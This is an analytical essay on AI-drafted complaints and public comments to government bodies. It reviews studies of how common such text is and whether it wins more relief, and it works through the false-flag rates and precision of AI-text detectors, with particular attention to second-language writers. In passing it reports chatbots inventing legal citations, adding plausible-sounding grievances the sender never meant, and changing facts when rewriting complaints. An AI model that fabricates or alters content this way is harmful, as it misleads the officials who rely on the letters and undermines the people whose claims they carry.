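Even a detector that never flagged human-written text would shut out real people. Suppose a landlord refuses to return a cleaner's deposit. She works nights and her written English is shaky, so she tells a chatbot what happened, reads the letter it drafts and sends it to the council. The council's detector correctly flags the letter, and nobody reads it. How often this would happen depends on how many people write this way, and the best evidence on that comes from financial complaints in the US.

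### How much of the text is AI's

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus and forwards them to the company for a reply. For years it also published complainants' accounts with their consent. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 of these accounts from January 2022 to August 2024. (Weixin Liang was also first author of the 2023 study of TOEFL essays.) For complaints from before ChatGPT, their method estimated an AI share of 1.5%. The true share was presumably zero, so 1.5% is the method's baseline error. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024.

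The method estimates the AI share of a whole pool of text without judging any single complaint. Suppose the word "furthermore" appears in 1% of sentences that people write and 9% of sentences that chatbots write, and that it appears in 2.4% of the sentences in this month's complaints. Then

AI share = (2.4 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 17.5%

These percentages are invented, and the real calculation uses many words at once. A man who often uses the word "furthermore" raises the estimate slightly, but he isn't accused of anything. The researchers took the human word frequencies from 2021 complaints. For the AI frequencies, they had a language model reduce complaints to bullet points and then expand the points into full text.

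Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI complaints whose proportions they knew. It estimated the AI share at 1.8% when the true share was zero, 12.2% when it was 10% and 26.5% when it was 25%. Since these estimates are about two points too high, the 17.7% figure probably means a true share nearer 16%. But the method also misses AI text that people have heavily edited, so Liang and colleagues call their figures a lower bound.

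In the third quarter of 2024, the share was 19.9% in areas where fewer adults than the state median have a bachelor's degree, and 17.4% in other areas. The gap was a little wider within highly urban areas, at 21.4% compared with 17.8%. These are differences between neighbourhoods, so they can't prove that less educated individuals use AI more. But they go against the usual pattern, in which educated people take up new technology first. The urban-rural gap did follow the usual pattern, with 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere.

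Those figures are more than two years old, and no newer estimate of the same kind has turned up. The evidence for 2026 is mostly staff impressions. A senior caseworker for a Labour MP said that half the emails her office receives involve AI in some form (Сизов, 2026, *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*, a Ukrainian version of a Guardian report). In Wales, Rhondda Cynon Taf council's annual report on social services complaints notes an increase in the likely use of AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Staff who guess from style can make the same kinds of mistakes as detectors.

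Updating the American estimate will be difficult. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complainants' accounts, which it called misleading, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026). A council can still use the pooled method on its own inbox, with letters from before ChatGPT as the human sample, to estimate roughly how much AI text it receives without flagging any individual letter.

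### Whether AI-assisted complaints succeed more often

The same CFPB data record whether a company closed each complaint with money, with some other remedy such as correcting a credit report, or with only an explanation. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They ran each through a paid detector and counted it as AI text only if it scored 99% or higher. A second paid detector agreed with the first on 94.1% of texts.

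By this measure, 9.8% of complaints were AI text in March 2024. Liang and colleagues found a higher share, 15.3%, seven months earlier, but their pooled method also picks up a few AI sentences in an otherwise human letter. Shin and colleagues counted only whole complaints that the detector rated as almost certainly AI text.

If the 9.8% rate had still held in 2025, and if it also applied to complaints with unpublished text, a screen would have flagged about 650,000 of the 6.6 million complaints the CFPB received that year.

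Among complaints sent after ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of the AI texts ended in some kind of relief, compared with 39.9% of those that scored 5% or less. The gap alone doesn't show that AI helped, because people who use chatbots may have different problems or be more persistent. To better estimate AI's effect, the researchers looked at how many homes in each complainant's ZIP code had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both figures predated ChatGPT and predicted who would use AI. Bank staff handling complaints are unlikely to look up either figure, so if complaints from areas where the figures predicted more AI use began to do better after ChatGPT's release, AI was probably the reason.

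After adjusting for income, education, state, month and the subject of the complaint, Shin and colleagues estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a range of 4.9 to 8.9. As a check, they looked at 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that neither of the two ZIP-code facts predicted relief, which supports their reasoning. They also found that people who used AI would have been slightly less likely than others to win relief without it.

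At first, AI use grew fastest in the ZIP codes where the most residents speak another language at home, but by 2024 it had evened out across areas. False flags on second-language writers can't explain much of the early difference, because the detector flagged almost no text written before ChatGPT. But speaking another language at home, such as Spanish, is only a rough measure of weak English, since many bilingual people write English well.

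Three experiments tested whether wording alone makes a difference. The researchers had ChatGPT edit real complaints for clarity, coherence or professionalism while keeping the facts. Participants imagined that they handled complaints and rated how likely they were to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher, both among 301 members of the public and among 303 people who had worked in finance. When the edited and unedited versions were the same length, the gain shrank to 0.17 points. The compensation was hypothetical, but this is the clearest evidence that the same complaint does better when AI has edited it.

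The 6.9 points are less certain because the main model of Shin and colleagues adjusts for the type of product but not for the company. In *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, a separate analysis of complaints about bank accounts, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) found that the company's identity was by far the strongest predictor of how a complaint ended. Bank of America typically paid out in 30–50% of cases and Capital One in under 15%.

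Mass-produced letters are a second worry. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, found that 43% of 3.8 million published complaints were word-for-word copies of at least one other. McKenna, a fraud consultant who prepared the analysis with an AI model, links many of the copies to "credit washing", in which people dispute accurate debts as errors or identity theft until a credit bureau deletes them. Complaints from the big template families ended in non-monetary relief 45.8% of the time, compared with 20.6% for all others. If such letters spread fastest after 2022 in the same neighbourhoods that took up AI, some of the gain credited to AI would be due to the templates. The check on older complaints covers the years before ChatGPT, so it could miss this. The researchers did adjust for the content of each complaint, which should remove part of the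 problem.

Relief has also become harder to get, so an advantage measured in 2023 may not exist in 2026. Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported that fewer than 5% of cases were ending in relief by November 2025, though some recent cases were still open. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, argues that AI letters to airlines and hotels backfire. Travellers contact her, an ombudsman columnist, after a company has turned them down, so she sees the letters that failed.

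It still seems likely that AI helps some people who would otherwise explain themselves badly. Shin and colleagues conclude that dismissing AI-assisted complaints would hurt vulnerable people most, and a council that discarded the cleaner's letter would take away the help that made it readable. The researchers also used a detector, but its errors only made a statistic less precise, while the same error by a council leaves someone without an answer.

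### Does the sender have to be the author?

Some people would defend the council by arguing that a letter matters partly because someone took trouble over it. An official who receives a page about a bus route can infer that the writer cares, since it took an evening to write. The official can't infer much if a chatbot can produce the page in ten seconds.

The best evidence for this view comes from hiring. Narayanan's collection of examples, *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, highlights a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on a freelancing site. Letters written with AI got 51% more callbacks, but the link between a letter's fit to the job and callbacks became 51% weaker. Employers turned to applicants' work history, which is harder to fake.

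Effort has never depended only on how much people care, though. Schmitz and colleagues list the burdens of dealing with government, including learning the rules, writing in legal language and putting up with repeated, dispiriting contact. These burdens are much heavier for the cleaner than for a solicitor, so if the cleaner gives up, that doesn't mean she cares less about the money.

The opposing view is that people have always had others draft their complaints. Solicitors do it for a fee, daughters for their fathers, and unions and campaigns for thousands of people at once. Schmitz and colleagues note that claims firms have long sent in templated claims for things like delayed flights. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the American legal definition of a "consumer" that applies to its complaints includes an agent or representative acting for someone. Companies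 may return a complaint if an unauthorised third party sent it, and they returned 63,200 on that ground in 2025. The rule depends on whether the complainant gave permission, regardless of who wrote the complaint.

On this view, the test is whether the sender means what is in the letter. That is a better test than authorship, but it isn't always easy to pass. A solicitor asks questions and has professional duties, while a chatbot may add a grievance because it sounds plausible. The planning objector who asked ChatGPT for more arguments, and was offered flood risk and heritage, may not have seriously meant those parts. Someone who sends a letter unread has endorsed very little of it. A detector can't distinguish either of these people from the cleaner, who read her letter and agreed with every line.

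The two views give different answers depending on what people send.

When a tenant complains that her landlord kept her deposit, the council needs to know whether he did and whether he had grounds to. If he had none, she is owed the money even if she is only mildly annoyed. The council learns almost nothing from how much effort she put into the complaint, but it matters a great deal that she endorses what it says, because she has to stand by the facts. To decide whom to help first, the council can look at what is at stake, such as whether she needs the deposit to rent her next flat.

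Everyone who signs a petition endorses words that somebody else wrote, and signing has always taken almost no effort. Politicians used to be impressed by the effort that went into collecting names. Corpus and colleagues found that Change.org's AI writing tool changed the petitions but not their outcomes, so more polished writing doesn't seem to have won more support. An office needs to check whether the signers are real.

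An engineer tells a regulator that a certain valve sticks in freezing weather. If she attaches test results, staff can check them, and it doesn't matter who wrote the accompanying text. If her evidence is that she has watched the valve stick for 20 winters, staff have to take her word for it, so it matters that the claim comes from a real engineer who means it, since a chatbot could make it up. The case for requiring effort from commenters is also strongest for technical comments, because an expert may need an hour to find the flaw in one that took a minute to generate. Ten of those would take more than a working day.

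The effort argument is also right about personal letters that a politician reads to find out how strongly people feel. If 40 residents each sent a page about the bus route, she used to be able to assume that each had spent an evening on it. But discounting the flagged letters wouldn't restore that signal, because it would count against a man who spent an hour correcting a chatbot's draft but not a woman who spent a minute copying a campaign's human-written paragraph. Like the employers, the politician can look for other evidence, for instance by asking residents how often they take the bus.

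### Invented citations and padding

AI drafting does make more work for the people who have to answer. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes British councils and caseworkers facing more and longer complaints, some citing irrelevant or nonexistent sources. In Lee's *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (2026), lawyers for US mortgage companies report made-up citations and long-discredited arguments in lawsuits that people file without a lawyer. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) quotes a description of the CFPB as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", and a proposal would cut the bureau's complaints team by 40% from its early 2025 size.

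Even real citations take time to check. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints filed in US federal courts by people without lawyers. Among complaints not written on a court form, those flagged as AI had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 in unflagged complaints from the same period and 3.98 in complaints from before ChatGPT. In a 4,000-word complaint, that is about 24 citations, up from 16 before ChatGPT. If each takes five minutes to look up, the clerk spends an extra 40 minutes. Among complaints written on court forms, the flagged ones cited less law than the others.

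An office can judge all this from the content. It can check whether a cited case exists, and an invented case is useless whether a person or a chatbot made it up. McKenna found 32,012 complaints containing a passage that misquotes a Missouri case from 1926. The passage had circulated among people trying to escape debts since the early 2000s, long before chatbots, and spread rapidly after a TikTok video in November 2024. Running those complaints through a detector would not have shown the CFPB whether their legal claims were correct.

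An office can often ignore legal errors in an ordinary complaint. A housing officer knows the rules on deposits, so if the cleaner's letter cites a case that doesn't exist, he can disregard the citation and ask the landlord for the money. A judge has less freedom, because the other side may have to answer each argument.

Changes to the facts are more serious because the office can't spot them by looking something up. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite CFPB complaints in the styles of different kinds of people and told them to preserve every fact. Two AI auditors then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One judged that 3.3% had changed a fact in a way that could affect the outcome, and the other put it at 11.7%. The cleaner's risk may be lower, because rewriting in a new persona is a bigger change than tidying up a draft and a small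 model wrote the audited texts. If her letter says she paid a £900 deposit when she paid £600, the council will find out when it asks for the receipt, as it would if she had mistyped the figure.

Priest also had three AI systems decide what remedy each version deserved. They responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in the facts than to changes in style, although two versions of the same complaint still got different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. At least these systems could judge complaints mostly on their facts.

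The reply is weaker when the problem is padding, because staff have to read a long letter before they can tell which parts were unnecessary. But a detector doesn't measure length, so it would flag the cleaner's single page as readily as 40 pages of generated argument about a neighbour's extension.

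## Counting the people a detector would wrongly flag

When a council screens its inbox with an AI-text detector, it gets a single list of flagged letters. Some were written with a chatbot, and others were people's own writing, flagged by mistake. To estimate how many people were wrongly flagged, the council needs the base rate (the share of submissions that AI wrote), the detection rate and the false positive rate.

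### A docket of 20,000 comments

A docket is the public file on a proposed rule, including the comments. Suppose a federal agency's docket holds 20,000 comments and staff run a detector on all of them. Every rate in this example is hypothetical:

- AI wrote 10% of the comments.
- The detector flags 90% of the AI-written comments.
- A tenth of the people who wrote their own comments did so in a second language. The detector wrongly flags 5% of their comments.
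- It wrongly flags 0.5% of the comments that everyone else wrote.

AI wrote 2,000 comments, and the detector flags 1,800 of them. People wrote the other 18,000. Of those, 1,800 are by second-language writers and produce 90 false flags. The remaining 16,200 produce 81, for a total of 171 false flags.

Second-language writers are a tenth of the human writers but 53% of the people wrongly flagged. The agency would probably still be pleased with the overall results. The false positive rate is 171 out of 18,000, or 0.95%, and precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 1,800 out of 1,971, or 91.3%.

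Now suppose AI wrote only 1% of the comments and nothing else changes:

| | AI wrote 10% | AI wrote 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written comments | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 180 |
| False flags on second-language writers | 90 | 99 |
| False flags on everyone else | 81 | 89 |
| All false flags | 171 | 188 |
| Overall false positive rate | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Precision | 91.3% | 48.9% |

The detector wrongly flags about the same number of people in both dockets, but in the 1% docket most of its flags are wrong because there is so little AI text to find. The general formula is

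precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. With these values of d and f, precision drops below half once AI writes less than about 1.04% of the comments.

Precision also differs between groups. Suppose second-language writers use AI as often as everyone else, so that AI wrote 200 of their 2,000 comments in the 10% docket. The detector correctly flags 180 of those and wrongly flags 90 that people wrote, so one flag in three on this group is wrong, compared with about one in 21 for everyone else. In the 1% docket, 99 of the 117 flags on second-language writers are wrong. An officer who has heard that 91% of the detector's flags are correct would trust a flag on a second-language writer's comment far too much.

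A campaign can take steps to lower the detection rate, but honest writers do not, so a real docket could have fewer correct flags and just as many false ones.

Few dockets are as large as this one. Marcum and Paine counted 19.77 million published comments across 62,432 rulemaking dockets, an average of about 317, though a small number of dockets received most of them. At the example's rates, a docket of 317 comments would contain about three false flags, too few for staff to notice a pattern in who was wrongly flagged. Agencies that use the shared federal comment site published about 1.52 million rulemaking comments a year from 2016 to 2025. If they had all screened at these rates, they would have wrongly flagged roughly 13,000 comments a year. The true number could be very different, because many comments are copies of the same letter.

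### False positive rates in independent tests

Since 2025, several researchers who don't sell detectors have tested the leading commercial ones, and most found very few false flags on human prose of a few hundred words. Pangram 4 had very few on the old web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. So did both Pangram and GPTZero on the older abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* and, in their June 2026 versions, on the passages Epoch AI tested. Originality.ai flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 passages, 16 of them fiction.

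The essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* are probably the closest match to civic submissions, because real people wrote them to an institution that would judge them. The essays were 250–500 words long. For those from 2020 to 2022, the false positive rate was 0.0–0.1% for Pangram's "AI" label and 0.1–0.3% for GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label. Counting "mixed" labels as well raised Pangram's rate to 1.4–2.8%.

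The same essays give some evidence on whether false flags keep landing on the same people, which the Reddit study left open. Each applicant submitted at least five essays. In 2020, Pangram labelled 1.4% of essays "AI" or "mixed", but 6.3% of applicants had at least one such essay. If the flags had kept landing on the same few people, only about 1.4% of applicants would have had one. They were spread almost as widely as they would be by chance, so people who write often are more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once.

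Short texts are harder. Jabarian and Imas included 200 Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, closer to the length of many petitions and complaints. This table applies some of the measured rates to the 18,000 human-written comments in the first version of the docket:

| Human text tested | Detector and what counts as a flag | False positive rate | False flags among 18,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
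| Old web pages | Pangram 4, "AI" or "mixed" | 0.01% | about 2 |
| Admissions essays | Pangram, "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% | up to about 18 |
| Admissions essays | GPTZero, "AI" at high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 18–54 |
| Admissions essays | GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed" at any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 180–290 |
| Admissions essays | Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 250–500 |
| Amazon reviews | Pangram, fitted threshold | 0.5% | 90 |
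| Amazon reviews | Originality.ai, fitted threshold | 1.7% | 310 |
| Amazon reviews | GPTZero, fitted threshold | 2.4% | 430 |
| Passages of about 500 words | Originality.ai, default | 3.8% | 690 |

The estimates range from 2 to 690 people, partly because they cover different products, kinds of text and definitions of a flag. An agency using Pangram could wrongly flag far more people if it acted on "mixed" labels than if it acted only on "AI" labels.

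The rates for reviews come from thresholds that Jabarian and Imas fitted separately to each genre. With Pangram, a restaurant review counted as AI at a score of about 0.002, but a novel had to score 1.0. When they used a single cutoff of 0.5 for all genres, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. GPTZero's rate stayed at 0.7% for every cutoff they tried from 0.1 to 0.9, so raising the cutoff within that range wouldn't have protected anybody.

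A threshold set on one collection can also flag a very different share of human texts in another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in an English benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Janga and Zhan set a word-predictability detector to flag 5% of all their 50-token human texts. It flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. An average rate can hide differences between kinds of text, just as the docket's 0.95% hides differences between writers.

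Results outside English are worse. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, the commercial detectors Originality.ai and ZeroGPT wrongly flagged 8% and 38% of human-written articles, respectively.

It's hard to say whether the example's 5% for second-language writers is realistic. Measured rates for this group have ranged from 2% to 23% with a single product, depending on the language. The admissions study found no evidence that GPTZero flagged international applicants more often, but those applicants wrote English well enough to apply for a master's degree. The rate may be quite different for someone who struggles to write a housing complaint in English.

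### How much AI text the detectors catch

The detectors are very good at catching text that a model wrote from a short prompt. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none of 297 such passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Jabarian and Imas found that, with fitted thresholds, Pangram missed at most 0.5% of AI-written Amazon reviews, Originality.ai at most 1.6% and GPTZero at most 5%, whichever of four models had written them.

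At the same cutoff of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 2.7% of texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.3% of texts by Claude Opus 4. An office can't choose which chatbot residents use, so its detection rate could change when a popular chatbot gets an update.

Text length matters here too. On texts under 50 words, GPTZero missed up to 13% of AI-written Amazon reviews and 20% of restaurant reviews, while Pangram missed up to 1.5% and 6.7%. Each figure is based on a few dozen texts.

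Detectors also miss more AI text when the AI starts from a person's own draft. Of the 2013–2015 abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash refined, Pangram missed about a third and GPTZero more than 60%. When Gemini instead wrote a new abstract from the full article, Pangram missed 2.6% and GPTZero 15.7%. If most people who use AI for a public comment start with their own draft, the example's 90% detection rate is too high. The office may not mind missing these comments, since their writers did much of the work themselves.

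### What vendors claim

GPTZero and Pangram both advertise false positive rates below 1%. The independent results above that count only "AI" labels are consistent with this, except for GPTZero's on short reviews.

Pangram 4's advertised rate of one false flag per 24,000 documents is a much stronger claim. If it were exactly right, a test on 20,100 human texts would produce about one false flag on average, and two or more about one time in five. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 old web pages, which fits the claim reasonably well. But web pages are mostly written by people with something to publish, and the test left out pages under 500 characters and cut the rest off at 750 words.

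Researchers who run independent tests often depend on the vendors for access. GPTZero gave the admissions researchers free use of its software, and the researchers who tested abstracts thanked Pangram for the use of its own. This is no reason to dismiss the results, especially since the researchers who tested abstracts were very critical of both products.

### AI text in US dockets

The base rate is the hardest number to find because nobody knows which comments AI wrote. Two published estimates for US dockets differ widely.

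Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes running Pangram on every comment in two proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission. One was about replacing old telephone networks and the other about satellite licensing. Of the 144 comments, Pangram labelled 131 fully human and 2 fully AI-generated. (Claude wrote the post itself, from prompts by the institute's president, Scott Wallsten, and the post says so.)

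Lambert's *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes (Student Financial Aid)* (2026) covers comments to the US Department of Education about student grants and loans. Lambert is the director of marketing and sales at Originality.ai, whose detector flagged 215 of 707 comments (30.4%) as likely AI.

The two studies differ in almost everything besides who commented, so they don't show that students and colleges use AI for comments about 20 times as often as telecoms companies do.

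Different detectors can disagree on the same texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, including 108 that Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. The AI share would therefore be about 40% by GPTZero's labels, instead of 50%. Pangram flagged 14.9% of research abstracts from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%.

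They also counted different things. Technology Policy Institute's headline figure of 1.4% covered only fully AI-generated comments. Including comments with any sign of AI would have raised it to 9%. One such comment was a filing by Embratel TVSAT, a satellite company. Pangram scored its first seven passages, on subjects such as foreign ownership, as human, but many later ones, on more routine technical rules, scored above 50%. Originality.ai doesn't use a "mixed" label, so it would have had to classify the whole filing as either human or AI.

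The FCC filings came mostly from industry, trade groups and advocacy organisations and often contained long legal arguments, while the education comments averaged about 200 words. Lambert left out education comments under 100 words, which removed 417 of the 1,124. If AI had written none of the short ones, the AI-written share for the whole docket would be 19%.

Neither study corrected its figure for the detector's errors. There is a simple way to do so:

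true AI share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

With the error rates Epoch AI found for Originality.ai (3.8% false flags and 99.7% detection), the education figure falls from 30.4% to about 28%. With the rates Jabarian and Imas found at a cutoff of 0.5 for text by Claude Opus 4 (0.1% false flags and 63% detection), it rises to about 48%. Neither pair of rates comes from education comments, so the true figure could lie outside this range. But for false flags alone to account for 30%, they would have to be far more common than in any of the English-language tests of Originality.ai above. AI probably helped write a substantial share of those comments, though some of the writers may only have asked it to tidy their own words.

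The correction matters even more when the flagged share is small. Pangram flagged two of 144 FCC comments. If its false positive rate were 1%, it would flag one or two even if people had written all 144. Its measured rate is nearer 0.1%, so at least one of the two flags is probably correct. With so few comments, though, the share it would flag in similar dockets could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

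An uncorrected count of flagged pages can include human-written ones flagged by mistake. Pew Research Center ran an open version of Pangram on samples of English-language web pages. In early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the detector flagged 1.09% of pages on .com addresses and 0.41% on .gov addresses. In early 2026 it flagged 9.35% and 0.76%. The increase on .com pages is far too big to be detector error, but false flags could account for more than half of the 2026 .gov figure.

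Lambert also reports that 84% of the flagged education comments mentioned eligibility for aid and 77% mentioned accountability, and concludes that the most important policy topics attracted the most AI text. That doesn't follow, because she gives no such percentages for the unflagged comments, which may have mentioned these topics just as often. The flagged comments were also longer, averaging 250 words compared with 185, so they had more room for any given keyword.

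At the worked example's detection and false positive rates, about 57% of the comments flagged in a docket of 20,000 would be AI-written if AI wrote 1.4% of the docket, and about 98% would be if AI wrote 30%. An agency that applied the education figure to a technical docket would therefore trust its flags far too much. Running one detector on both dockets and on older comments to the same agencies would give a better estimate. The pooled method from the study of consumer complaints would also work.

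### How many texts a test needs

As noted earlier, a detector can flag none of 30 old letters and still have a false positive rate of about 10%. The same reasoning works for a test of any size. If the true rate is p and the test has n separate texts, the chance of seeing no false flags is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is approximately

p = 3 / n

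If a detector flags none of n human-written texts, the 95% upper limit on its false-flag rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 human texts with no false flags.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the web pages that AI search engines cite, reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero. The researchers checked 200 human texts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, the detectors would wrongly flag 270 people in the docket.

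The rule applies separately to each group an office wants to protect. If a tester draws 3,000 texts and a tenth of them are by second-language writers, the upper limit for those writers is 1%, even if the detector flags nothing. This is how the limits would look for the 1,800 second-language writers in the first docket:

| Texts by second-language writers, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate | Second-language writers who could be wrongly flagged |
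|---|---|---|
| 29 | about 10% | 180 |
| 91 | 3.3% | 59 |
| 300 | 1% | 18 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

The first two sizes are the number of proficient speakers' essays in the Czech study and the number of TOEFL essays in the 2023 study. Ninety-one essays were more than enough to show that an average false-positive rate of 61% wasn't due to chance. But if a new detector flagged none of the 91, the vendor couldn't claim on that basis that it was safe for second-language writers.

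A test that produces a few false flags has to be larger to give the same upper limit. With one false flag the limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. Pangram 4 wrongly flagged two of 20,100 web pages, which gives an upper limit of 0.03%, or about 6 people in the docket. That is the strongest result for any detector here, but the test covered web pages in general, not any particular group of writers.

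Jabarian and Imas suggest that a public body or company set a cap on the false positive rate and adjust the detector's threshold to meet it. They tried caps as low as 0.01%. But even if a detector flagged none of their 1,992 human texts, that would only show that its false positive rate is below about 0.15%, 15 times the strictest cap, so an office could set its threshold this way and still not know whether it had met its own limit.

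The texts also need to be independent of each other. Epoch AI's 495 passages came from 99 authors, five each. If a detector tends to clear or flag all of an author's work, the effective sample is closer to 99 texts than 495, and the upper limit on the false-flag rate is closer to 3% than 0.6%. False flags on old web pages tended to cluster on the same sites, possibly because of page templates.

Federal agencies published hundreds of thousands of comments a year for several years before ChatGPT, enough for a large test. At the average prices Jabarian and Imas recorded in 2025, scoring 3,000 texts would cost about $70 with Pangram or $170 with GPTZero. The sample would need to include many short comments. In dockets related to AI, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that form comments of less than two pages had a median length of 113 words, far below the 500 or so in Epoch AI's test.

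Such a test would give the agency a good estimate of the detector's overall false positive rate. Rates for second-language or disabled writers would be much harder to estimate, because the agency would need 3,000 old comments known to come from each group. We found no published test of this kind on public comments.

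## What error rate a public body could defend

In the worked example of 20,000 comments, the detector flagged 1,800 comments correctly and 171 wrongly. Whether the agency could defend that record depends on what it does with flagged comments and how much worse it is to lose a real person's comment than to keep a fabricated one.

### When discarding does more good than harm

Let C be the harm of losing a real person's submission. Let B be the benefit of removing a fabricated one, meaning one that somebody sent under an invented name or the name of a person who never agreed to it. If a share p of the flags land on fabricated submissions, discarding a flagged submission gains B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. The gain outweighs the cost when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

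p > C / (B + C)

Suppose the agency decides that losing a real comment is nine times as bad as keeping a fake. Discarding flagged comments is then justified only if more than 90% of them are fake. If every AI-written comment is a fake, p equals the detector's precision, which was 91.3% in the example, so discarding narrowly passes. Removing 1,800 fakes gives a benefit of 1,800 B, losing 171 real comments does 171 × 9 = 1,539 B of harm, and the net benefit is 261 B.

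The same inequality gives a limit on the false positive rate. This table assumes that the detector catches 90% of AI text and that all AI text is fabricated:

| Harm of losing a real submission | Flags must be right more than | Highest false positive rate if AI wrote 10% | Highest false positive rate if AI wrote 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as keeping a fake | 50% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
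| 99 times as bad | 99% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

On English texts of a few hundred words, the best commercial detectors have met most of these limits when only the "AI" label counted as a flag. No test has been large enough to confirm that they meet the last one. GPTZero's 2.4% error rate on short Amazon reviews exceeds most of the limits in the table.

Wrongly assuming that all AI text is fabricated weakens the case for discarding flagged comments more than false flags do. If half of the 1,800 correctly flagged comments came from real people who had a chatbot draft their own views, only 900 of the 1,971 flagged comments (45.7%) would be fabricated, and discarding them all would leave the agency with a net loss of 8,739 B.

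A better detector wouldn't fix this. Even with no false flags, only 900 of 1,800 flagged comments, or 50%, would be fabricated. The fabricated share of flagged comments can never exceed the fabricated share of AI-written submissions, so under the nine-to-one weighting, even a perfect detector would be good enough only if at least nine in ten AI-written submissions were fabricated. Schmitz and colleagues mostly found ordinary people using AI in good faith. A docket flooded by a single campaign could be very different, but an agency that suspects such a flood usually has other evidence of it.

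Nobody has measured C or B, and their ratio depends on what people send. In a consultation that publishes percentages, losing a real reply and keeping a fake one each change the count by one, so for the count the two errors are equally bad and it is enough for 50% of flags to be right. In the earlier example, the council discarded 270 forgeries and 72 genuine replies, so 79% of its flags were right. That is enough if only the published figure matters, but not if losing a real reply is nine times as bad as keeping a fake one. For complaints the ratio is probably far above nine. A fake complaint about damp may waste one visit by an officer, while losing a real one can leave a child sleeping next to mould.

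The rule also adds up gains and losses across everyone, which many people would reject because enough small improvements to a docket can outweigh silencing someone who did nothing wrong. Someone who believes each resident is owed a hearing would want a limit on C-type errors regardless of the total.

### When the limit relaxes

The required precision depends only on the ratio of C to B, so a milder response lowers the bar only if it spares real people more than it spares fakes. Here are some invented values, in units of the benefit of removing one fake completely:

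| What happens to a flagged submission | Harm if it is real | Benefit if it is fabricated | Flags must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff discard it unread | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Staff give it half weight | 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| The office labels it, but still reads and answers it | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% |
| A person checks the sender, losing 1 real submission in 10 and catching 8 fakes in 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |

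Giving a flagged submission half weight halves both the harm and the benefit of discarding it, so the detector has to be just as accurate as discarding would require. Labelling the submission can be better because the office still answers the argument. That holds only if officials read labelled comments, and Brookings doubted that they would read them fairly.

If a flag only prompts staff to check when a batch of messages arrived and from which addresses, it does almost no harm to an honest sender. A detector used this way needs only to be better than chance and worth the staff time.

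### A limit on the average or on the worst-affected group

In the worked example, 90 of the 171 false flags fell on second-language writers. At 9 B of harm per false flag, the 1,800 second-language writers bear 810 B in total, and the other 16,200 people bear 729 B. Second-language writers therefore bear ten times as much harm per person, although everyone who takes part gets the cleaner docket.

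An agency that limited the average false positive rate to 1% would approve this detector, even though its rate for second-language writers is 5%. If the agency applied the limit to the worst-affected group instead, it would have to raise the threshold until at most 18 second-language writers were falsely flagged. If the rate for everyone else also fell to a fifth of its current level, there would be about 34 false flags in all. The detector would miss more AI text, but if a lost comment counts nine times as much as a fake, total harm would still fall as long as the detector caught more than about 28% of the AI text.

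With some detectors, raising the threshold changes little, as Jabarian and Imas found with GPTZero. An office using such a detector has to drop it or use its flags for something milder than shutting people out.

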